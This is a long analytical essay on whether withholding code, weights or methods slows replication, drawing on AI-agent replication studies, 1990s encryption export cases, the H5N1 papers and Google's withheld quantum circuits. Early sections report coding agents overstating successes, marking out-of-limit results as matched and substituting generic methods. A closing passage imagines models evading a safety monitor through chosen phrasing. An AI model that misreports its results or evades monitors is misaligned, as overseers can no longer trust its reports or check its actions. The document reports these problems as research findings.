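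A reader who runs an agent many times still has to recognise the run that worked, and the agent's own reports can be wrong in either direction. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes when the grader confirmed only 10, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 when the grader confirmed 27. An experienced team can look through the results and find the good one, but a small group that is new to the method may not be able to. Cheap agents therefore don't entirely remove the small group's disadvantage.

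Of the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues' software could classify, 33% came with code, data and weights, 44% with code and data but no weights, and 13% with data but no code. Most machine-learning researchers now share their code, at least at this conference, even though those in the 2019 survey rated it well below a description of the method as something they had to share.

### Four papers and 158 matched targets

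*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, July 2026) seems to point the other way. Hans and Bilionis gave OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, four papers and forbade it to use the authors' code. The agent worked through each paper three times, starting from scratch each time. Across the twelve runs, it set itself 158 targets and matched all of them. Each run took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

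Their method was designed to prevent the failures that are so common in RECLAIM:

1. The agent lists every result it intends to reproduce and writes down how it will judge a match.
2. It restates the paper's method and records a guess wherever the paper leaves something out.
3. It works on one target at a time, while a separate program logs every command and output.
4. Automatic checks reject copied figures and results with no experiment behind them.
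5. If the agent stops early, a prepared message tells it to reopen its files and continue.

The perfect score somewhat overstates the agent's success. The 158 targets include the same results up to three times, and the papers contain about 50 separate claims. The agent also chose the targets and the standard for each match. Hans and Bilionis therefore checked 13 numerical results separately, using fixed error limits based on the accuracy the papers reported. Over three runs each, 37 of the 39 values were within the limits. The other two had errors of 4.8%, where the limit was 1%, and 16.4%, where the limit was 10%. The agent had recorded both as matched.

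A more serious problem is that GPT-5.4 may have learned the methods in training. One of the papers, from 2016, introduced SINDy, which discovers equations from data. Two others, from 2017, introduced physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy known physical equations. Both methods became famous, and other people have published many programs that use them. Forbidding the agent to open the papers' original code doesn't remove anything the model learned from those programs, and Hans and Bilionis did not test for this.

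The fourth paper is a better test. It is from 2023 and describes a less familiar method, which Bilionis helped to develop. The agent matched its targets in all three runs, typically in about two hours. But the paper gives no single error figure, so the agent had to reproduce qualitative features, such as a probability distribution with two peaks. Such features are easier to get right than a precise number, and the paper could also have been in the training data of a model from 2026.

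The study therefore shows that missing code does little to protect an established method. It is much weaker evidence about a safety result that nobody has yet discussed or reimplemented. RECLAIM's papers without code are better evidence about new results, because their authors had released no program that a model could have memorised. The agents also worked differently in the two studies, and differences in checking and persistence may explain much of the gap between 15% and 100%.

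### What papers leave out and where agents find it

Even a paper that describes its method "in full" usually omits many of the details needed to replicate it. PaperBench (Starace and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate papers from the 2024 ICML conference without the authors' code. The original authors helped write detailed lists of what a successful replication must contain. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used those lists to measure how much a reader could learn from the papers alone. The text of 23 papers fully specified only 45.4% of 8,921 requirements, and only 37.3% of those about writing the code. Missing settings, such as learning rates, accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

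On these figures, a researcher who publishes the paper but keeps the code withholds more than half of what a reader needs. Yet agents now score well on PaperBench's simpler version, which grades the code they write but does not check whether it reproduces the results. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reached 73.7 out of 100 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the same comparison, an earlier system, PaperCoder, scored 45.1 and a recent rival, DeepCode, scored 73.5. Some of the improvement comes from better underlying models.

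Part of the explanation is that agents can use other people's code to work out details a paper leaves out. ReproAgent first lists everything the paper asks for. It then looks at how related projects, especially ones the paper cites, handled the details, though the rules exclude the paper's own code. Finally, it writes the program file by file and checks each file against the list. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much such code helps. Its agents consulted a library of techniques from related papers, each linked to working code. With the full library, o3-mini scored 53.2 on five PaperBench papers. Removing the code lowered the score by 4.6 points, while removing the descriptions of techniques lowered it by only 1.1.

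The Brown students had also used Grover's code to rebuild GPT-2. Withholding code therefore delays others less when most groups doing similar work publish theirs, as they now do in machine learning. The delay would be longer for work unlike anything public, which may include some theoretical alignment research but does not include a new variation on RLHF.

High scores for written code call for some caution because, as Hu and colleagues warn, agents often produce programs that run without errors but replace the paper's method with a generic one. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research by AI, lists the same problem among the field's main weaknesses. Another benchmark, ResearchCodeBench, tests whether models can implement ideas from recent papers as code that runs, which catches programs that only look right. But a program can pass a narrow test and still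 fail to give the published result, so RECLAIM sets a stricter standard by requiring the agent to obtain the number itself.

Liu and colleagues want researchers to publish packages written for agents instead of people, containing the reasoning, the code with every setting explained, the raw results and a record of failed attempts. Such a package is closer to a runnable result than an ordinary code release. In a test on 15 papers, with harder tasks counting for more, agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 64.4% of the work with these packages and 57.4% with the paper and its public code. The gap is hard to interpret because the researchers built the packages partly from PaperBench's lists of requirements, which the agents were then tested on. Still, the 57.4% score shows that a fairly recent model struggled with much of the work even when it had both the paper and the code.

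The record of failures had a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues gave agents five open-ended engineering tasks, each with an official solution to improve on. Some agents received notes on what earlier agents had tried, and they found a useful first step sooner on all five tasks. In one task, an agent read a note and began writing a small Rust library after 9 minutes. The agent without notes worked on less useful ideas first and noticed the same possibility only after 395 minutes.

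By the end, the agents with notes were ahead on three tasks and behind on two. On one of those two, the agent without notes found a better design that nobody had recorded, while the agent with notes kept to an approach the notes recommended. Even so, a few lines of prose about what worked and what failed saved an agent hours, so a researcher who withholds her code but candidly describes her failed attempts may slow capable readers very little.

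The packages would also make tiered access easier because they keep the reasoning, code, history and results in separate folders. Liu and colleagues propose hiding the results from agents that check a paper, so that the agents can't copy the expected numbers. A publisher could use the same structure to give everyone the reasoning but share the code and failure records only with a safety group.

### How fast missing code is losing its effect

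None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026. The best recent evidence about leading models comes from OpenAI, whose staff give research tasks to agents every day. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents working without any help completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Rebuilding a method from a paper is more like writing code than monitoring a training run, so the overall figure of 46% may overstate how well agents can do it.

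Longer tasks are also more relevant, because rebuilding a method usually takes a person more than four hours. OpenAI's previous report, in September, covered tasks of four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) notes that more than half of the successful ones needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI adds that OpenAI excluded uncertain outcomes from its success-rate charts. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and their agents can use the company's existing code, while an outsider's agent that starts from a paper has neither advantage.

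Still, the success rate doubled in seven months. The odds of success rose from about 0.3:1 in March to 0.85:1 in October. If they grew by the same factor again, agents would complete about 71% of two-to-four-hour tasks by May 2027. Two figures from one company are weak evidence for a forecast, and agents might stall on whatever makes the remaining tasks hard. But a researcher who withholds code today, hoping for a year of protection, should expect much of it to disappear before the year ends.

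In the invented example from the start, working from prose instead of code took a company 5 extra months, although rediscovery capped its delay at 3, and took safety researchers 10. Suppose agents now do three quarters of that extra work:

| | Company's delay | Safety researchers' delay |
|---|---|---|
| Without agents | 3 months | 10 months |
| Both have agents | 1.25 months | 2.5 months |
| Only the company has agents | 1.25 months | 10 months |

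If both sides have equally good agents, withholding code matters less for everyone, and the trade becomes slightly less bad. Each month of delay for the company then delays safety researchers by two months instead of more than three. If only the company has good agents, the figure is eight months. The real situation is probably in between. Anyone can pay for a good commercial agent, but Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI run up bills of $23,000 a day, and leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released.

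Agents have so far done little to reduce the price of a large training run. Every experiment in RECLAIM needed at most 96 hours on one H100 chip, and the speedrun programs finished in minutes, so this evidence covers results that take little computing to test. If reproducing a result takes millions of dollars of computing, withholding the weights would still delay everyone who can't pay, including most safety researchers outside the leading companies.

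## Encryption software that could be exported as a book but not on a disk

In the 1990s, the United States government let a printed book of encryption programs leave the country but required a licence to export the same programs on a disk. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. OpenAI chose for itself which form of GPT-2 to give outsiders, whereas here the government made that choice for American programmers. Opponents of the rule timed the delay that printing caused and swore to the results in court, so it is unusually well documented.

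### Why encryption was on the Munitions List

Strong encryption was on the same export list as tanks and body armour. In *Declaration of William J. Lowell*, the director of the State Department's export-licensing office explained that breaking German and Japanese codes had shortened the Second World War and that American forces still depended on reading hostile messages. Products that only checked passwords or ran cash machines were exempt, and officials could license others case by case.

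The government had first tried to control the research itself. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) recounts how academics began publishing important work on encryption in the 1970s. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send the agency their papers for comment. Officials then concentrated on products, which they could control through export licences.

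In 1992 the US government agreed to approve some encryption products for export quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and an intruder with a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed more than 5,000 years to try every 56-bit key of DES, the government's standard for encrypting unclassified data.

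### Karn's book and disk

On 12 February 1994, Phil Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. Its last part prints the source code of several encryption programs. The department cleared the book on 2 March because it was already in the public domain. A week later Karn asked about a disk containing the same source code, and on 11 May the department ruled that the disk was a "defense article" and needed an export licence.

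Robinson (1994), who then ran the licensing office, pointed out that the disk held each program in a separate file. A user could easily compile these files into instructions a computer can run. Karn appealed twice, and in its final refusal the U.S. State Department (1995) distinguished "know-how", which explains how something works, from software that "can function to encrypt communications".

Karn sued, and in December 1995 he measured how much work the disk saved. Karn, in *Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, describes turning the 18 printed pages for Triple DES, a stronger version of DES, into a working program:

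| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Photocopying the pages | 5 minutes |
| Learning to use a scanner, then scanning | 90 minutes |
| Correcting errors until the program compiled | 50 minutes |
| Writing a test | Under 5 minutes |
| Finding the errors that the test revealed | About an hour |

The work took three and a half hours in total. The last error was a wrong number in the printed listing, which Karn corrected using the description of DES earlier in the book. Two secretaries at his lawyers' firm also typed out the 18 pages, without the programmer's comments, in a combined 2.77 hours (Tuthill, 1995, *Declaration of Barbara Tuthill*). They would still have had to correct the result.

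Karn was a party to the case and not a typical reader. He had been programming for about twenty years and had written part of the DES code in the book. A beginner might have needed days, but one with an internet connection didn't need the book. In *Supplementary Declaration of Philip R. Karn, Jr*, Karn reports that he found the disk's entire contents on an Italian site in about ten minutes and downloaded the Triple DES code in 1.7 seconds.

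Judge Charles Richey dismissed the case, *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, on 22 March 1996. Karn had conceded that the book took "greater effort and time" to use than the disk, and Richey thought this made it rational to treat them differently (Richey, 1996). He refused to consider whether the control still did any good when the code was already abroad, because he regarded that as a foreign-policy question for the President. The ruling is therefore not evidence that a delay of a few hours protected anyone.

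### Scanning 6,000 pages of PGP

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program by Philip Zimmermann, used keys far longer than the export rules permitted. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface designed for scanners. In *new source of PGP sourcecode*, Hortmann (1995) described rebuilding version 2.6.1 from the book at the University of Bremen. The foreword warned that exporting the book might be illegal, but he noticed international booksellers selling it anyway.

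On 30 December 1996, the government added an exemption for printed code to its regulations but reserved the right to control print that was easy to scan. Zimmermann's company used the exemption in mid-June 1997 to publish the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes, with about 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that Ståle Schumacher and other activists bought the books and had them taken to Norway for scanning. Schumacher, who had already released an international version of an earlier PGP, said the company had no part in the project.

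Scanning the pages was easier than proofreading them. On 24 June 1997, Green wrote to a mailing list that the organisers were looking for volunteers outside the United States to check 100 pages each (*Re: New PGP signatures*). Volunteers needed a computer that could run a program for correcting errors page by page, but they didn't need a scanner. Green was replying to a programmer who complained that he couldn't do much with PGP 5.0 until the scanning was finished.

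By 13 August, about two months after the books came out, the code was on a University of Oslo website, according to IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported*. At Karn's pace, leaving out the hour he spent learning to use the scanner, one person would have needed about 830 hours to copy the code, or five months of full-time work. Sixty volunteers could have done it in about 14 hours each. The delay was short because the work could easily be split among many people. It affected only those who wanted a legal copy, because somebody had already posted the code on a Dutch site without claiming that the export was lawful.

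### Whether source code is speech or a device

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, objected to a different part of the rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn any input into a short code that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could easily build an encryption system around a hash function, and he wrote one called Snuffle to prove it. Its source code filled less than four pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one.

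Daniel Bernstein described his encryption algorithm, Snuffle, in a mathematical paper, in source code and in English instructions that translated the code almost line by line. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of them. In June 1995, after he sued, the department exempted the paper but not the instructions.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put programs on his website to show students how computers work. Posting them counted as export.

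| Work | Form | Officials' decision |
|---|---|---|
| *Applied Cryptography* | Printed book | Free to export |
| *Applied Cryptography* | Disk | Licence needed |
| Snuffle | Paper with equations | Licence needed at first, then free |
| Snuffle | English instructions | Licence needed |
| Snuffle | Source code | Licence needed |
| Junger's textbook chapter | Print | Free to export |
| Junger's textbook chapter | Electronic file | Licence needed if it contained controlled programs |

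The decisions on Snuffle show that officials considered more than whether material was on paper or disk, since they treated prose as software when it was precise enough for a programmer to follow mechanically. Yet they cleared a book containing a complete Triple DES program while restricting Bernstein's code, which couldn't run.

The government accepted that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, but argued that it was controlling only what the code could do. In *Junger v. Daley*, Gwin (1998) agreed. He reasoned that a recipe only instructs a cook, while source code does the job itself, like the circuits in a telephone.

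The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the opposite view in Bernstein's case on 6 May 1999, by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that programmers write source code for people to read, and that a computer can't use it until somebody compiles it. She said cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations, and compile it so that others can test their ideas. She also rejected the argument that anything functional loses protection, because computers would soon respond to spoken commands and she did not think this should let the government censor speech.

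Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, called encryption source code a building tool. He argued that compiling it takes a few keystrokes and that most people who want it have no interest in discussing it. He accepted that Bernstein himself used it to express ideas and might win a narrower case about his own work, but he did not think this justified striking down the rules for everyone.

I find Fletcher more convincing on researchers and Nelson on the typical user. Both descriptions can be true of the same file, which is why the majority relied on the licensing procedure as well as the nature of code. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy. Applications referred to the President had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher held only that such a system could not apply to scientific expression.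 She did not say that all software is speech, and she left open the status of compiled programs.

The court withdrew its ruling for Bernstein in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed its rules. Bernstein also challenged the new rules, without success, in a case that lasted until 2003.

Junger's appeal produced the more durable ruling. Writing for another appeals court in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000, Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He added that national security can outweigh this protection, and that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the two. He sent the case back to the trial court to be judged under the new rules. Neither case settled whether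 the government could require a licence for encryption source code.

### The rules of January 2000

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Anyone could now post publicly available encryption source code if they notified the government and the code required no fee for commercial use. Companies could sell most mass-market encryption abroad, with keys of any length, after a single review. Sales to foreign governments remained more restricted. Nearly six years after his first request, Karn had what he wanted and let his case lapse.

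Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to commerce and politics. Online business needed encryption, and foreign competitors were ready to supply it. Programmers around the world were writing software together and sharing the source code, so there was often no single exporter to control. Five committees of the House of Representatives had passed a bill to loosen the controls. The court cases added some pressure, and changing the rules spared the government a possible defeat in the Supreme Court.

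### Who had to wait

The export rule's distinction between books and disks delayed skilled programmers by hours for a single cipher and by weeks for a large program. It hardly delayed people who were willing to use an unofficial copy. Foreign intelligence services and well-organised criminals, whose messages mattered most to the NSA, were among those best able to find one.

Ordinary users waited much longer for strong encryption because finished products needed export licences. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere was expensive, and it made clear to foreign customers that they were getting the worse product. Many companies therefore sold everyone a version weak enough to export, which left Americans with worse security too. Diffie and Landau conclude that export controls held back the widespread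 use of encryption for about forty years. They worked for Sun Microsystems, which had a commercial interest in looser rules, and they acknowledge that encryption was also hard to build into communication systems and hard to market.

For the NSA, allowing the export of books did little harm. Intercept equipment has to pick out messages worth recording within a fraction of a second, and it can do so as long as most messages are unencrypted. A few thousand enthusiasts using PGP didn't change that, but building encryption into every email program would have.

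Most of the other burdens fell on law-abiding people. Bernstein and Junger spent years in litigation over short programs for research and teaching, and Fletcher found evidence that others in the field were censoring themselves. EFF's *Legal Cases* (2003) reports that Karn was refused again in 1996, after he asked to export Triple DES software to protect the foreign branch of an American company, which Americans owned and staffed.

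### How far the comparison with AI research holds

The encryption cases suggest that withholding a convenient form of a result mostly hurts readers who are short of time or follow the rules. They also show that the boundary between a description and a program is unstable. In 1995, turning Bernstein's English instructions into software still required a human programmer, but an AI agent could now do much of that work.

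But publishing a printed listing is quite different from publishing an abstract idea. The book and the disk both contained code, so a reader of the book only had to copy it accurately. Mistakes were easy to detect because the listing came with test values that a correct program would reproduce. AI papers leave far more for the reader to work out, as the tests with agents showed. Karn's three and a half hours are therefore close to the shortest delay that withholding code can cause, and are little help in estimating how long the delay could be.

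PGP gives a rough idea of how much more work it takes to build a program from ideas than from printed code. Karn pointed out that its cipher took up only 16 of the 895 pages in the MIT Press book. The rest of the code handled tasks such as creating keys and interacting with the user. Somebody who knew only the cipher's mathematics would have had to write most of a usable program, which takes far longer than typing 16 pages.

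Encryption software also runs on any personal computer, without the data and computing power that AI training code needs. A rule that allowed only print would be a real barrier to sharing a trained model's weights, since the 1.5 billion parameters of GPT-2 would fill three million pages at 500 numbers a page.

The biggest difference from AI research is that export controls were legally binding. They slowed the spread of encryption because large companies had to obey them when selling products, however well those companies understood the code. An AI researcher who publishes a paper but keeps the program private places no such limit on companies.

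## Findings published without their methods in virology, protein design and quantum computing

The exported books contained every line of the encryption programs. Researchers in other fields have tried to publish their findings while keeping the method for a few readers or for themselves. A US advisory board asked for this in 2011, after two groups had written papers on bird flu. Microsoft tried it in 2025 with a study of how companies screen DNA orders, and Google in 2026 with a way for a future quantum computer to break a common kind of encryption using fewer resources.

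### Bird flu papers without their methods

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Two groups with US government funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, studied whether it could become contagious among mammals. Each produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a model for humans. Fouchier submitted his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka to Nature.

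Before either paper came out, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both. In December 2011 the government relayed the board's advice, which was to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The members gave their reasons in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Until these experiments, nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread between mammals. The members thought the conclusion alone would prompt governments to prepare, while the details could help somebody make such a virus. They were unanimous, and they called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

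The advice was not binding. Gottron and Shea (2013), in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress, explain that the health department had no authority over the journals and had once failed to persuade a journal not to publish a sensitive paper. The government could bar publication of basic research only by classifying it. Both journals still chose to delay publication. According to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), their editors would consider removing the details only if flu researchers and health officials who needed them could still get them.

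That condition mattered because many of the people defending against the virus could do little with the conclusion alone. A health ministry could read that H5N1 might adapt to mammals and decide to spend more on vaccines, but a laboratory testing samples from infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for, and the board wanted to remove that information.

### The missing list of trusted readers

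In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and shortened papers under strict security and tried to work out how a system for sharing the details would work. Someone would have to decide who qualified, rule on applications and send the material securely to laboratories in many countries, and the recipients still might not keep it confidential. No such system existed, and the group did not think anyone could build one in time.

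Some participants also doubted that the cuts would protect anyone. Both groups had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could easily work out what was missing. The meeting agreed that removing the details was "not viable" for these two papers. It preferred full publication, after a further delay to explain the research to the public and review its safety.

Restricting the results also posed a diplomatic problem. Under an agreement that WHO's members adopted in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea point out that some countries might have seen restricted results as a breach of that agreement and become less willing to send samples. A rule meant to keep information from attackers could therefore have reduced the information available to defenders.

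The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority gave several reasons:

- The revised papers did not seem to give anyone a virus that was both highly lethal and easily spread, so the risk of misuse in the near term looked lower.
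- New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the specific changes could improve surveillance.
- Other countries might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be hiding useful health information.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would directly help somebody who wanted to misuse it. They also doubted that the benefits would arrive soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly contagious virus before it had spread. They thought the changes seen in the laboratory might even distract people from the changes that mattered in nature.

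It is hard to say which reason decided the vote, because the board never ranked its reasons and had also received a classified briefing. The members were now judging clarified versions of the papers. But they had also asked about progress on a system for sharing the details, and officials said they had not found one. In November NSABB described the choice as still "binary", between telling everyone and restricting the information severely, for example by classifying it.

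Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June, about four and six months after the government announced its request. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Nature's editors concluded that they would not consider removing key details from future papers or limiting those details to selected readers.

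### A repair before the paper

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to stop people from buying the instructions for a dangerous protein. Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign toxins on a computer and found that most of the redesigned toxins might get past this screening. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of discreet work on a screening "patch" that went to DNA companies around the world. *Science* published the study on 2 October 2025.

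The DNA companies therefore received a fix they could install without knowing how to design a protein that would have evaded the old system. Flu laboratories could not have received anything similar in 2012, because the sensitive details were the part that was useful to them.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that some people urged full transparency about the paper, so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. Microsoft settled on tiered access to the study's data and methods, which gives vetted readers more detail. It set this up with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from biology without holding back research. WHO's experts had lacked an organisation of this kind.

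Scientists who want to check the finding or design better screening need the tiers most, and the system helps them only if it handles applications well. If a doctoral student in a country with few biosecurity specialists waits six months for an answer, that student is little better off than if Microsoft had kept the methods secret. The system should be judged by how many people apply, how many it turns away, how long they wait and whether any details leak.

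NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* would extend the approach from papers to software. Drawing on interviews with more than 20 experts, it proposes that access to a tool should depend on how risky the tool is. It covers how to decide who is a legitimate user and how to verify applicants' identities. It also proposes that developers balance security against fair access, one of the difficulties the flu proposal had faced.

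### Proving that a circuit works without showing it

Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet rely on elliptic-curve cryptography. A large enough quantum computer could break it with Shor's algorithm, but nobody has built one yet. The size required depends partly on the circuit, which is the exact sequence of operations the computer carries out. In March 2026 a team led by Google published much lower size estimates than earlier researchers had, but did not publish the circuits behind them.

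Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that one version of the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer's memory. It also needs at most 90 million Toffoli gates, the resource-intensive operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. The team estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run it in minutes. Earlier estimates of the number of physical qubits were about 20 times as high.

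The Google researchers had previously published attacks of this kind in full, but they now thought quantum computers were close enough for a detailed circuit to help criminals or hostile states. Responsible disclosure usually allows a few months for repairs. Replacing a whole currency's cryptography takes far longer, so the team held the circuits back without setting a release date. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google had consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to follow the same practice.

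A cryptocurrency has value only while people trust it, so an unsupported claim that someone can break it may do damage even if the claim is false. The team therefore published a zero-knowledge proof to support its estimate. Such a proof convinces readers that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true.

A blog post by a security company, Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), illustrates the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. Somebody runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof that the program ran correctly. Anyone can check the proof, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's case the secret input was a circuit, and the program was a test of that circuit:

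1. The program reads the secret circuit and uses it to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so Google can't simply choose easy ones.
2. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops with an error if any answer is wrong.
3. It counts the qubits and operations and checks that they are within the published limits.
4. Separate software turns the completed run into a short proof that anyone can verify.

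A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1% of inputs would have a 0.99⁹⁰²⁴ chance of passing, or about 4 in 10⁴⁰. A circuit with much rarer errors might pass, but that hardly matters because Shor's algorithm works even if the circuit fails occasionally.

The circuit does only one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, which the full attack repeats 28 times. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives the total as

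Toffoli gates for the attack = 28 × (gates for one addition + 196,608)

where the last number covers looking up values in a table. Google's proof puts one addition at no more than 2.7 million gates, which makes about 81 million for the whole attack and fits the published limit of 90 million. The proof also gave away two facts about the design, but earlier researchers had already made the same choices.

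The computer scientist Scott Aaronson heard about Google's plan early. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he compares it with the work of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in 1940 how much uranium-235 a chain reaction needs. They kept the number secret because it was surprisingly small, and so a reason to start building a bomb, whereas Google published its number and withheld the method.

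### A forged proof and an open match

On 17 April, about two weeks after Google's announcement, Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's circuits. It passed Google's original checker by exploiting mistakes in Google's test program, not through a discovery in quantum computing. One mistake let a circuit perform Toffoli gates without the program counting them, so the forged circuit appeared to use none when it really used almost 6 million. Another let the circuit erase information in a way that a real quantum computer can't.

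Google repaired the program, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific claims. But for two weeks the proof gave outsiders less assurance than it appeared to. Although the mathematics was sound, readers also had to trust several pieces of software that few of them could examine. Trail of Bits found the mistakes only because Google had released its simulator and detailed instructions, and this openness made Google's claims about the secret circuit more credible.

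The secrecy ended after two months, when André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, published circuits of about the same size on 1 June and released the code. He wrote that he was following the usual practice of making such results fully reproducible. Google's appeal to other teams had therefore failed to persuade the first outsider who could match its work.

Craig Gidney, who had found the improvement at Google a year earlier, congratulated Schrottenloher the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that the main idea was already in print. Four months before announcing the proof, his group had published a way to do multiplication with fewer qubits in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Multiplication is also the part of the secret circuit that uses the most resources. Anyone who read the earlier papers could combine their ideas, as Schrottenloher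 did. To protect the circuit, Google would have had to withhold the paper on the other algorithm, which was not about breaking encryption.

Gidney had never expected the secret to last the year. He gives three reasons why such proofs fail. First, announcing a secret draws attention to it, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Second, knowing that a solution exists can give a solver most of the help they need. Third, violent people can learn from a proof whom to threaten. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

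His point about attention soon gained support from a public contest called ECDSA.Fail, in which more than a hundred people and their AI agents tried to reduce the number of qubits and Toffoli gates needed for the same step. A program checked every entry, and contestants could build on one another's circuits and documented failures. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, score each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates, with lower scores being better. By 26 July the best entry had a score of 1.50 billion, half that of Google's better circuit.

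| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, best score on 26 July | 1,151 | 1.3 million |
| ECDSA.Fail, adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

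The contest entry's task was easier than that of Google's circuit, because an ordinary computer supplied one of the two points. The adapted version in the last row removes most of that advantage and still scores about a third lower than Google's, although the groups count resources in slightly different ways. The contestants also benefited from published designs, including the multiplication idea that Schrottenloher had used. Their speed therefore doesn't show how quickly they could have worked from Google's announcement alone.

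Owners of cryptocurrency could act on the estimate without the circuit, because cryptography that resists quantum computers already exists and they can install it without knowing how the attack works. They mainly needed a reason to hurry and some grounds for believing it, and the proof provided both once Google had repaired the checker. The argument for withholding a method is therefore unusually strong in this case.

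Even so, the two-month delay in 2026 protected no one, because an attacker can't use the circuit without a quantum computer that nobody has. The secrecy may also have led defenders to underestimate the threat. If Google had published its circuits in March, others could have started improving them immediately, and defenders might have learned sooner that the attack needed even fewer resources than estimated.

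### Whether an alignment result could travel this way

Microsoft's approach would apply best to a flaw in a safety tool. Suppose a researcher finds that models can evade a monitoring program by phrasing their plans in a certain way. She could send a fix to the few companies that run the monitor, wait until they install it, and then publish the finding, sharing the full method only with people who study such monitors. The companies have strong reasons to cooperate, and there are fewer of them than flu laboratories.

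A new training method is different because there is no fix to distribute before publication. Defenders need the method itself, as the flu laboratories needed the list of changes. Microsoft could also safely tell DNA makers about the problem because they were not competing to build toxins. But for an alignment researcher who worries about capabilities, the companies best placed to apply her method safely may be the ones she hopes to slow down.

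If she wants to share the method with a trusted group, the flu case suggests that she should choose its members before she has a result. The journals, the board and WHO all saw the need for a list of readers, but they began to discuss it only when two papers were ready to print. NSABB later advised institutions to review risky projects from the planning stage onwards. A safety organisation could likewise agree in advance who may see a sensitive result, who decides and when the restriction ends.

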